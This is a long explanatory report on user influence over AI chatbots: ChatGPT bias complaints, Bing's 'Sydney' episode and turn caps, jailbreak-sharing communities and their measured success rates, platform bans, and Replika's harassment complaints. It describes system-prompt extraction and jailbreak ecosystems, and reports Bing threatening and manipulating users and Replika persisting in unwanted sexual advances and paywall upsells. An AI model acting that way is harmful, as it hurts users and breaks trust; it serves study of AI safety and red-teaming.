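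The post also warned that taking customisation to the extreme would risk creating "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI published this more than two years before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flattering by default. The earlier warning, however, was about people choosing a chatbot that agreed with them.

### How much users had to do with it

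OpenAI said it wrote the post in response to outputs that users had shared, and it thanked "the ChatGPT user community" for holding it accountable. The credit was general, but the post's timing and wording support it. Altman had already made two of the post's main promises, more neutral defaults and more control for users, in his tweet on the day of the Trump poem. The phrase "within broad bounds" appears in both the tweet and the post. The row over the poem probably explains why OpenAI published its plans that February.

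According to Semafor, OpenAI was considering a personalised ChatGPT before the row began, so the row explains less about where the plans came from. The Verge quotes Altman saying in January that users should eventually be able to write a few pages about their values and have the AI act accordingly, because "it should be your AI".

OpenAI also faced pressure from people other than its users. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, interpreted the post partly as a response to criticism of Microsoft's and Google's new search chatbots, since Microsoft's ran on OpenAI's technology. CIO Dive mentions growing scrutiny from legislators. A researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told USA Today that OpenAI had "overcorrected" in trying to avoid another Tay.

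The press played a different part in each dispute. When Alba and The Daily Beast wrote about racist and sexist replies, they were reporting what Piantadosi and other users had posted. In the dispute over political bias, National Review published its criticism first, and users then supplied many more examples, without which the complaint would probably have attracted much less attention. Musk's part is harder to classify because he posted on Twitter like other users but was also a co-founder of OpenAI with an enormous audience. His reply to the Trump tweet may have influenced Altman more than thousands of other replies.

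OpenAI's choice of what to publish suggests that the political complaints influenced it most. Racist and sexist replies had drawn much of the criticism in the first weeks, but the guidelines OpenAI released covered political and controversial topics. If only Piantadosi and people with similar concerns had complained, OpenAI might well have kept correcting individual answers without publishing its guidelines.

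OpenAI also seems to have learned from the political complaints. John Schulman, another of its co-founders, told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT", and that better decisions in collecting the training data might have lessened the problem. OpenAI had hoped the launch would reveal issues it didn't know about, and this is the clearest example its staff gave. Schulman probably learned of it from Twitter, which he checked constantly in the days after the release, rather than from the contest.

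## Bing Chat in February 2023: conversation limits imposed and loosened

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, while OpenAI was dealing with the row over the Trump poem. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, and four days later it began raising the limit. It credited users' feedback for both decisions. But a user had described the fault that prompted the limit on Microsoft's own support forum three months earlier.

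### The complaint of November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on the forum that an AI chatbot named "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature it was testing in Bing. By Gupta's account, the chatbot turned rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, 2023). Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled those many people received the following February. Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023).

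Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Microsoft's forum representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was "regarding a Bing issue" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). She may never have heard of Sydney, since Microsoft had said very little about the test.

Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney since late 2020. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* cites sources who said the chatbot had far less personality until late 2022. OpenAI had given Microsoft a much stronger model in the summer of 2022. Gupta's complaint may therefore have been an early sign that a chatbot that had caused little trouble for two years had begun to behave differently.

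Probably no one acted on Gupta's thread. On 19 February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the thread, and bloggers passed it on, including Willison (2023) in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

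Microsoft was probably adjusting its models for months without anyone on the team having read Gupta's post. A Bloomberg report, carried by The Irish Times as *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023), suggests otherwise, since it describes months of work on hostile replies like those posted on the forum. But the Microsoft statement it quotes mentions only "insights" from testing earlier models. Parakhin's admission is more specific, and he had no reason to invent it.

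### From the launch to Roose's article

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as an "AI copilot for the web", at first for a limited group of testers (Microsoft, 2023). According to Warren's sources, it had planned the event for late February but moved it up to counter Google's chatbot, Bard. Testers did not know they were using GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, until Microsoft confirmed it in mid-March (Fortune, 2023).

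On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, announced on Twitter that he had got Bing to reveal its system prompt. The prompt called the chatbot Sydney and instructed it not to disclose that name. Marvin von Hagen, another user, obtained the same text and posted it the next day. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the prompt was genuine. The leak did no obvious harm, but it gave users a name to ask about, and the chatbot often responded badly to questions about its rules. When von Hagen asked Bing what it thought of him, it found his tweets through a web search and replied that "my rules are more important than not harming you".

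Other testers were posting hostile conversations on Reddit and Twitter. In one, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and told a user who disagreed to apologise. On 13 February a Reddit user called mirobin described how Bing became hostile when shown an article about the leaked prompt. The technology site Ars Technica, which had published the article, repeated the test and got similar replies. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2023) on 14 February that the company expected mistakes during the preview.

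That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing for two hours. He writes in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) that he asked early on about the chatbot's code name and operating instructions, which he knew from the leak, and then encouraged it to describe its hidden desires. After about an hour it called itself Sydney and declared its love for him, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. A filter appeared to delete one message, about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, but not the declarations of love.

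Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on 15 February. Scott called Roose's conversation with Bing "part of the learning process" and said of such behaviour, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." He also said Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. Roose's article appeared the next day, and the newspaper put it on its front page.

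### Microsoft's diagnosis and the cap

Also on 15 February, Microsoft published its own account of the first week in a series of posts headed *The new Bing & Edge*. Testers had given 71% of the AI-written answers a thumbs up. In sessions of 15 or more questions, though, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

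These causes can reinforce each other. A chatbot's model takes in the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply, so an angry exchange becomes part of the text it is continuing. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* adds that the model sometimes could not tell its own replies from search results or the user's messages. The explanation fits Roose's conversation well but von Hagen's less well, because in his case the chatbot was reacting to material it had found through a web search.

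In its 15 February post, Microsoft suggested a tool for restarting a conversation but did not mention a compulsory limit. On 17 February, it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and Bing's reply as one turn. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said the change was "based on your feedback", that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

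The 1% figure greatly understates the cap's effect because it counts only conversations of 50 or more messages, or about 25 turns, which is five times the new limit. A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% lasted at least seven turns, so the five-turn cap would have cut off at least one conversation in ten. The cap was also only a third of the length at which Microsoft had said problems began.

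Microsoft had good reason to start with a strict limit because it could not yet reliably control long conversations. It also made Bing end conversations about feelings or Sydney with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue. Warren found that Bing now also refused many other questions.

Many users were furious. Some called the chatbot useless, others said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, and a few argued that Sydney had been sentient. Microsoft could much more easily satisfy the users who wanted enough turns to finish a search or a piece of work than those who missed the personality that had alarmed Roose.

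### How the limits rose

On 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* said that many users had asked for longer chats and promised to raise the daily limit to 100 soon. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media and credits users' feedback with the change. However, one extra turn per session was a small concession, and Microsoft had already said on 17 February that it would explore higher limits.

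Microsoft also announced that it would test a choice of tones. "Precise" would give short answers focused on search, "Creative" would give longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" would fall in between. This addressed some of the anger about the cap, but Microsoft had already written on 15 February, before it imposed the cap, that it was considering a switch between precision and creativity.

When Microsoft released the tones at the beginning of March, it said it had also corrected behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained" Bing's replies. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports that Jordi Ribas, who led the Bing division, asked people on Twitter whether to keep two tones or three. Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* from June still list all three, but it is unclear how much the replies to Ribas influenced the decision to keep them.

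Larger increases in conversation length depended on engineering work. On 24 February Parakhin announced a new tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. According to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), this system made version 96 of the system prompt possible, and Microsoft needed that version in place before it could allow more turns. When Microsoft raised the session limit to ten turns on 8 March, its vice president Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).

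Users could still get quick answers from the managers on Twitter. In early March the session limit accidentally fell from eight to six, and several people contacted Parakhin. He apologised the next day and said the limit was mostly back to normal (tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, 2023). By mid-March, according to Neowin (2023), the most common request was for a way to save chats. This suggests that the limits no longer bothered most people much.

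Microsoft tested a limit of 20 turns per session over a weekend in late March, then kept it. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) gives the date as 25 March. The next increase came more than two months later, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave | Source |
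|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confused the model | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Increase promised on 21 February | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | None | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | The system was "holding up fine" | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Progress on quality | Neowin |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | None | Neowin |
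| 25 March | 20 | 200 | Weekend test, later made permanent | Huculak |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None specific to the limit | Neowin |

In September 2023 Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mainly to slow down bots (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). Hostile replies had not disappeared completely. In February 2024 the chatbot, by then called Copilot, told a user that it did not care whether they lived or died (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft blamed deliberate attempts to get past its safety filters.

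### What Microsoft could have found earlier

Microsoft defended its decision to test Bing in public by saying, in its post of 21 February, that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Mehdi told NPR that the company had not expected people to have hours-long conversations that turned personal, and that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among a million testers (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023).

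The statement of 21 February is plausible. Staff testing a search engine would mostly ask it ordinary search questions, and few would talk to it for hours about its secret desires. But Scott's claim that the problem was impossible to discover in the lab is much too strong. Roose found it in two hours by asking persistent questions. In a paper on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March, so its testers had time to try a few long conversations. Long sessions were not especially rare either. If 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, a preview with a million testers probably produced thousands of them.

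OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch that reducing Bing's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. A review by the board might not have predicted Sydney's behaviour, but it would have given people at both companies a reason to look for complaints from India.

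Gupta's complaint partly supports Microsoft's argument, because a member of the public found a problem that staff had missed. However, Microsoft did not need the February launch to learn of it. A smaller public test had already revealed the problem, but Microsoft failed to notice.

Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised that a chatbot misbehaved when provoked, especially after Tay. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that the release had not been responsible. He acknowledged that a company that tried to anticipate every interaction might lose to its competitors. Microsoft's decision to bring the launch forward suggests that it was worried about this.

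### Users or journalists?

Journalists probably influenced the cap more than ordinary users did. Hostile screenshots had been circulating for days when Microsoft published its diagnosis on 15 February, but the company proposed only a way to start afresh. Scott told Roose about a possible limit that same day, and Microsoft imposed one the day after Roose's article appeared. The idea predated the article, but Scott knew the article was coming, and the publicity probably made the decision more urgent.

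Roose had the most famous conversation with Bing himself, and reporters at the Associated Press and The Verge had their own. But the journalists also relied on what users had found. Roose's early questions drew on Liu's discovery, and Ars Technica's test followed a Reddit post. In its diagnosis of 15 February, published before Roose's article, Microsoft thanked people who were "writing and blogging" about their experiences. It also mentioned a few two-hour sessions, one of which may have been Roose's.

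Microsoft said it based the cap on feedback, which is true only in the sense that users had exposed the fault. There is little evidence that they had asked for shorter conversations, and many were angry when Microsoft imposed the cap.

Ordinary users had a clearer influence on the first increase. Microsoft cited their complaints as the reason and raised the limit within four days, while the press had mostly been worried about the chatbot's behaviour rather than the cap. Because Microsoft had already planned to raise the limits, users probably affected the timing more than the direction. They had less influence on the March increases, which depended largely on whether engineers could keep the model's replies coherent in long conversations.

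## Communities that shared jailbreak prompts, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the users who complained about Bing's conversation limits and wanted Microsoft to change them, most people who shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT wanted nothing from OpenAI, except perhaps that it not block their prompts.

### Who took part and why

Inie and colleagues found their 28 interviewees by approaching the people who posted most about breaking language models and asking each to suggest others. The community was still small in the winter of 2022–23. One interviewee thought at most a dozen people were active on Twitter, and said they exchanged ideas in group chats. The interviewees had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and only two called it jailbreaking. Others preferred words like alchemy and spellcasting.

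Most jailbreakers worked in their own time, and an attempt usually took from 15 minutes to an afternoon. One described thinking of something the model might do and then getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Another challenged friends and family to get the model to do things such as suggest crimes. Some also had outside motives. A few already tested models for a living, one hoped to be hired to do so, and one was pleased that about 100,000 people had seen a comic poem they got out of ChatGPT.

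Some interviewees were also worried about AI. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman did not have his company's models under control, because they would "break down immediately" when faced with a clever opponent. He cared whether a company could stop its model from doing something when it tried, but not much whether a chatbot said racist things. Several others doubted that the offensive replies in the news were the most harmful, and the harms they raised most often included misinformation and automated hacking. So the people best at finding failures did not necessarily agree with the press or OpenAI about which to fix first.

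People who shared jailbreak prompts were careful about credit. One interviewee, who had published a collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks, insisted that most of them were other people's work. Such collections were useful because few people kept good records, and most examples existed only as screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. Professionals also used this material. A member of a company's red team said that when the team first had to test language models, it started from scratch and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months. This is good evidence that the hobbyists' methods reached companies, since a professional tester had little reason to exaggerate amateurs' influence on the team.

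The study is less informative about people with bad intentions. All the interviewees had posted openly and agreed to talk, and all described themselves as harmless. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They also defined the activity as non-malicious, which excluded malicious users from the study. Women are probably underrepresented too, because only four of the twelve people they approached who were not men agreed to an interview. The interviews took place before jailbreaking became a mass hobby, so they describe the early experimenters well but may not describe the thousands of people who later copied their prompts.

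### How prompts spread

In early 2023, people looking for a working jailbreak had to search through old threads, many of which contained prompts that no longer worked. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, made this much easier by creating a website called JailbreakChat. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports that he filled it with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums and some of his own. Visitors could add more. He also started a newsletter about prompts, which he said had several thousand followers by April.

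According to *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), new prompts went through a brief check before they appeared on the site. Logged-in users could then vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it failed, and the site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt could sink in the ranking after OpenAI had dealt with it. A newcomer who knew nothing about language models could copy the prompt at the top of the page. OpenAI's staff could read the same page and see which gaps the most people had found.

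Piet and colleagues reconstructed the voting from 188 archived copies of the site made between February and December 2023. New favourites kept replacing old ones during the year, and they attribute such changes to companies training their models to resist known jailbreaks. The votes show only which prompts people said worked. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people used the prompts or what they used them for.

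JailbreakChat held only about 80 prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was a much larger survey, covering three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets from December 2022 to December 2023. It collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most contributors were amateurs. However, 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average, which would make about 3% of the accounts responsible for roughly 18% of the prompts. The most prolific account, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The study may overstate the share of casual contributors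 because it counts accounts rather than people. Someone who posted once on Reddit and once on Discord would count as two contributors with one prompt each.

Most jailbreaks disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similar wording and found 131 families, nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average and involved about two accounts. The eleven larger ones lasted 208 days, involved 24 accounts and appeared in seven of the sources. This is probably because people copied and adapted the prompts that worked and ignored the rest, which would have had much the same effect as the votes on JailbreakChat.

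During 2023, jailbreak sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to websites, especially FlowGPT, where users publish prompts for others to run. Until August, at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks appeared on Reddit or Discord. From September, more than 75% appeared on the websites. Before September, the websites had mostly received jailbreaks that were already circulating elsewhere, with an average delay of 23 days.

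Part of this shift may have occurred because people changed what they called a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues later checked the prompts by hand, using a copy of the data with more prompts than the original study had counted as jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, because these were role-playing stories that could only be used to produce explicit content. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts they examined were general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with almost any forbidden request. A company worried about weapons or fraud would care far more about general-purpose jailbreaks than about the stories.

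Some groups also tried to keep their prompts secret. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found that Discord users had explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. OpenAI could still have seen these prompts in its records whenever someone used them in ChatGPT, but it would have had to pick them out from millions of ordinary conversations.

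### How OpenAI responded

Shen and colleagues also tested how well the jailbreaks worked. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions in each of 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policies restricted, and combined these with 55 prompts from the eleven larger families. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. Because OpenAI kept older versions of GPT-3.5 available to developers, the researchers could run the same test on versions from three dates.

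| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered without a jailbreak | With an average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The first column is high because the restricted categories included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, and the model usually answered questions on those topics without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity. The March version answered 5% of those without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one.

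The March and June versions were almost equally easy to jailbreak, even though users had been posting and ranking prompts in public throughout the spring. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. People using ChatGPT itself may have had less success, since OpenAI could add a moderation filter to the model. When Shen and colleagues tried OpenAI's filter, it reduced the success rate by 43 percentage points for the most effective prompts but by only nine for the average prompt.

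By November, the success rate of more than 70% of the jailbreaks tested had fallen below 10%. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The new version refused even to add one and one if the question came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that refusals depended much more on the jailbreak's wording than on the request. But slightly altered versions of the best prompt still worked up to 86% of the time, and three prompts from smaller families worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

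OpenAI did not credit users with this fix, and it came too late for its timing to be much help as evidence. The best evidence is how the safeguard worked. A model that reacts to the wording of well-known jailbreaks was probably trained on them or on close copies, and OpenAI's staff had already described adding users' jailbreaks to the training data after ChatGPT's launch. They may have collected the prompts from websites or from the company's own conversation records. Either way, the people who wrote and shared the jailbreaks supplied the material for the fix.

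OpenAI could perhaps have acted sooner. Piet and colleagues trained a separate filter on jailbreaks from one month of 2023 and ran it on the following nine months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end. When they retrained it every week on its own past decisions, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Public jailbreaks evidently changed slowly enough for a company to keep up with them without waiting for a new model. This conclusion relies partly on hindsight, because the researchers built their filter on a model that did not exist in 2023. They also had to estimate from JailbreakChat's votes which prompts people were using on a given day.

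Reporting the problem privately seems to have achieved little. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other organisations whose models they had tested, and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report, though Shen and colleagues noted that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. The other companies may have acted without replying, but this response would not have encouraged researchers to report later jailbreaks privately.

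In the spring of 2023, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's jailbreak posts on Twitter and wrote that the company was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red teamers. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he added, according to Metz.

The exchange shows that a senior person at OpenAI was reading the jailbreakers' posts and considered them useful. It is weaker evidence that Albert gave OpenAI the idea of a bounty. Bounties were already common in the technology industry, and OpenAI had held its own feedback contest a few months earlier. Brockman also did not commit the company to anything, and a bounty limited to security holes would have paid Albert nothing for a jailbreak.

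An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. But it would warn or suspend users who kept entering prompts that broke its policies, and it might ban them. Jailbreakers like Albert could therefore lose their accounts for something that OpenAI's president praised in public.

### From forums to research

The communities also influenced companies indirectly, through academics. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of prompts for testing models. Interviewees commonly entered the field because they had seen users get around safeguards and share the results. One became interested after reading conversations on Reddit in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another noticed anonymous forum users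 discussing how to "tame" a social chatbot, and worked with colleagues to collect the forum's discussions as research data.

These collections matter because a developer who tests a model with one will mostly find the kinds of failure it contains. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list BeaverTails, a widely used set of about 30,000 questions and answers, as partly based on community red teaming. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues gathered from Reddit and Discord became part of the data for the filter that Piet and colleagues built two years later.

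The interviews are weaker evidence about what happens inside companies, because 15 of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Forum posts also motivated only some of them. Others came to the subject through competitions, European Union law or technical research, and one said he did not much like work that was "all about rewriting prompts", because it contributed little technically. Online posts evidently drew some researchers in, but the field would probably have grown without the posts once so many people were using chatbots.

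### Free testing or ready-made tools

People who publish jailbreaks often argue that they are testing the product for free. The company learns about weaknesses that its own staff missed, and the publicity gives it a reason to fix them. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, told Metz that jailbreaks are also an early sign of how people will use AI in ways its makers did not intend.

One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had a better argument. He wanted businesses that build products on language models to know about attacks that nobody could yet prevent, because "there are some applications that you shouldn't build." A private report to OpenAI would not have reached these businesses. His argument also holds when the model's developer cannot fix the weakness, which is when the case for free testing is weakest.

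The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that they let readers exploit a chatbot's flaws as well as learn about them. A screenshot can show that a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, but the full prompt lets every reader get the same explanation. One of Albert's users sent him a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a firebomb. The person who had published a collection of jailbreaks told Inie and colleagues that somebody had criticised him for turning jailbreaks into a new passion, but no other interviewee reported a similar complaint.

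Most people in these communities apparently came to read or use the prompts. When r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest subreddit devoted to the subject, had about 13,500 members, Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. They could extract only prompts posted in a standard format, so they probably missed some contributors. But even if they missed half, the subreddit had more than 30 members for every contributor.

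It is unclear how much harm the readers did. Shen and colleagues measured which questions a model would answer, but did not study what anyone did with the answers. They found that Dolly, a model anyone could download for free, answered 86% of the same forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Someone looking for harmful instructions in 2023 therefore had other options, though ChatGPT was much stronger and its answers were probably more useful.

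Coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise in computer security, works only if the company answers private reports and can produce a lasting fix before publication. In 2023 OpenAI had not visibly answered the researchers, and slight changes to a prompt could get around its November safeguard. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had predicted "sort of a race" in April, with new jailbreaks replacing the ones that companies stopped.

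A delay before publication might still have reduced the harm, because most readers were copying prompts they could not have invented. Jailbreakers could also have posted a screenshot publicly and sent the prompt privately to OpenAI, which would have given the company the same information and the same bad publicity. This would not have satisfied the people who wanted to use the prompts, who seem to have been the majority.

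Publishing a jailbreak was easiest to defend when the prompt was new and OpenAI might not have known about it. This defense was weaker once the prompt had spent months at the top of a public ranking, because OpenAI had had plenty of time to learn from it and keeping it public mainly benefited people who wanted to use it.

### Reddit's ban and X's new terms

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had attracted about 12,800 members in its first six months. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, and Reddit banned it. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, members received no warning. Visitors found a notice that the subreddit had broken Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

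Reddit did not explain how the subreddit had done this. Wired had meanwhile found members exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter photographs of women. In one case, a user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone replied with a fake image. The Star (2025) reports that Reddit removed both posts after Wired contacted it, and that a spokesperson cited its ban on intimate images made without consent. But Reddit banned the subreddit itself under its "don't break the site" rule, according to Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. The fake images may have contributed to the decision, but Reddit did not say so, and its rule against intimate images would have been more suitable if they were the main reason.

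Some users speculated that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb repeats this theory without evidence. It also describes the ban as part of an apparently coordinated effort by the major platforms, mainly because X changed its terms at about the same time.

On 16 December 2025, X announced in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* that users would be responsible for their prompts and the chatbot's replies from 15 January 2026. The announcement mentioned "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but did not describe them. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares the full terms with the previous version, from November 2024, and finds a new ban on trying to get around X's controls, including by "jailbreaking" or "prompt engineering or injection". Users who broke the ban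 could lose their accounts.

Reddit and X acted at around the same time, but their decisions had little else in common. Reddit closed a place where people discussed other companies' chatbots, while X restricted what people could do to its own. OpenAI's usage policies already warned users that they could lose access for getting around its safeguards, so X's rule was not especially new. X did not name any community or incident as the reason for the rule.

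The new clause could also affect people who test Grok to make it safer. The wording CryptoSlate quotes does not distinguish them from people who want to abuse it, as a safe harbour would. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had already warned that X's terms would "stifle independent research", but it objected mostly to older provisions, such as the penalties for collecting posts automatically. The clause may have changed since January, because ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, has recorded a new version of the terms dated 9 October 2026.

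PiunikaWeb reports that after Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, many of its members moved to Discord servers and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms. This probably made the prompts harder for casual users to find. It also made them harder for companies and researchers to study, and users on Discord had been asking each other to keep jailbreaks secret in 2023. The ban may therefore have reduced casual misuse while giving companies less warning of what more determined users were doing.

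Jailbreaks have not become rare. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security firm Mindgard had used a simple prompt to get graphic sexual and violent images from Grok, and that the same prompt had already worked on ChatGPT.

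## Companion chatbots: users who fought restrictions at Replika and Character.AI

Unlike most people who traded jailbreaks, users of companion chatbots, which people talk to mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, have pressed companies to lift restrictions. They have petitioned, demanded refunds and filled subreddits with protests. Within seven weeks, Replika users won back much of what the company had removed. Since late 2022, Character.AI users have campaigned against a filter on sexual content, but the company has added more restrictions.

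### Unwanted advances at Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Users create a companion, and in 2023 they could pay $69.99 a year to make it a romantic partner. Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid, according to Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). The app brought in about $2 million a month, according to Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

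Some users had never wanted a sexual companion. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) recounts that by January 2023 people had been complaining about unwanted sexual messages for almost two years. One reviewer who reported such messages claimed to be a minor. A rape survivor said the app had helped with her depression until her Replika told her it had dreamed of raping her. She wanted Luka to stop making sexual role-play the default, but she did not want it banned.

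In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) looked for similar complaints in Replika's Google Play reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They used a language model to search 35,105 negative reviews, checked the results by hand and found 800 complaints of sexual harassment. In 177 of these, the chatbot had persisted after the user objected. In 93, it had started a sexual or romantic conversation and then offered a paid subscription to continue. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

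The app's own controls often failed. Users said the chatbot had kept making advances after they voted replies down, told it to stop or chose a non-romantic relationship such as "brother". The true number of complaints was probably higher than 800, because the researchers excluded very short and very long reviews and did not check most of the reviews the model had not flagged. Still, harassment complaints never made up more than 3% of a month's reviews. They peaked in December 2022, when Luka extended its erotic "selfies" to male avatars.

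### The Italian order and the removal

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press reports about tests of Replika. The regulator objected that the app gave children unsuitable replies and asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Vice reported that Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of $21.5 million, nearly a year of Replika's revenue.

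Within days, users everywhere found that their Replikas deflected sexual role-play, sometimes with "let's change the subject". Luka did not explain why, and its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, had written on Reddit only that the company had added "safety measures and filters". Users wrote that the change was like losing a best friend, and the subreddit's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

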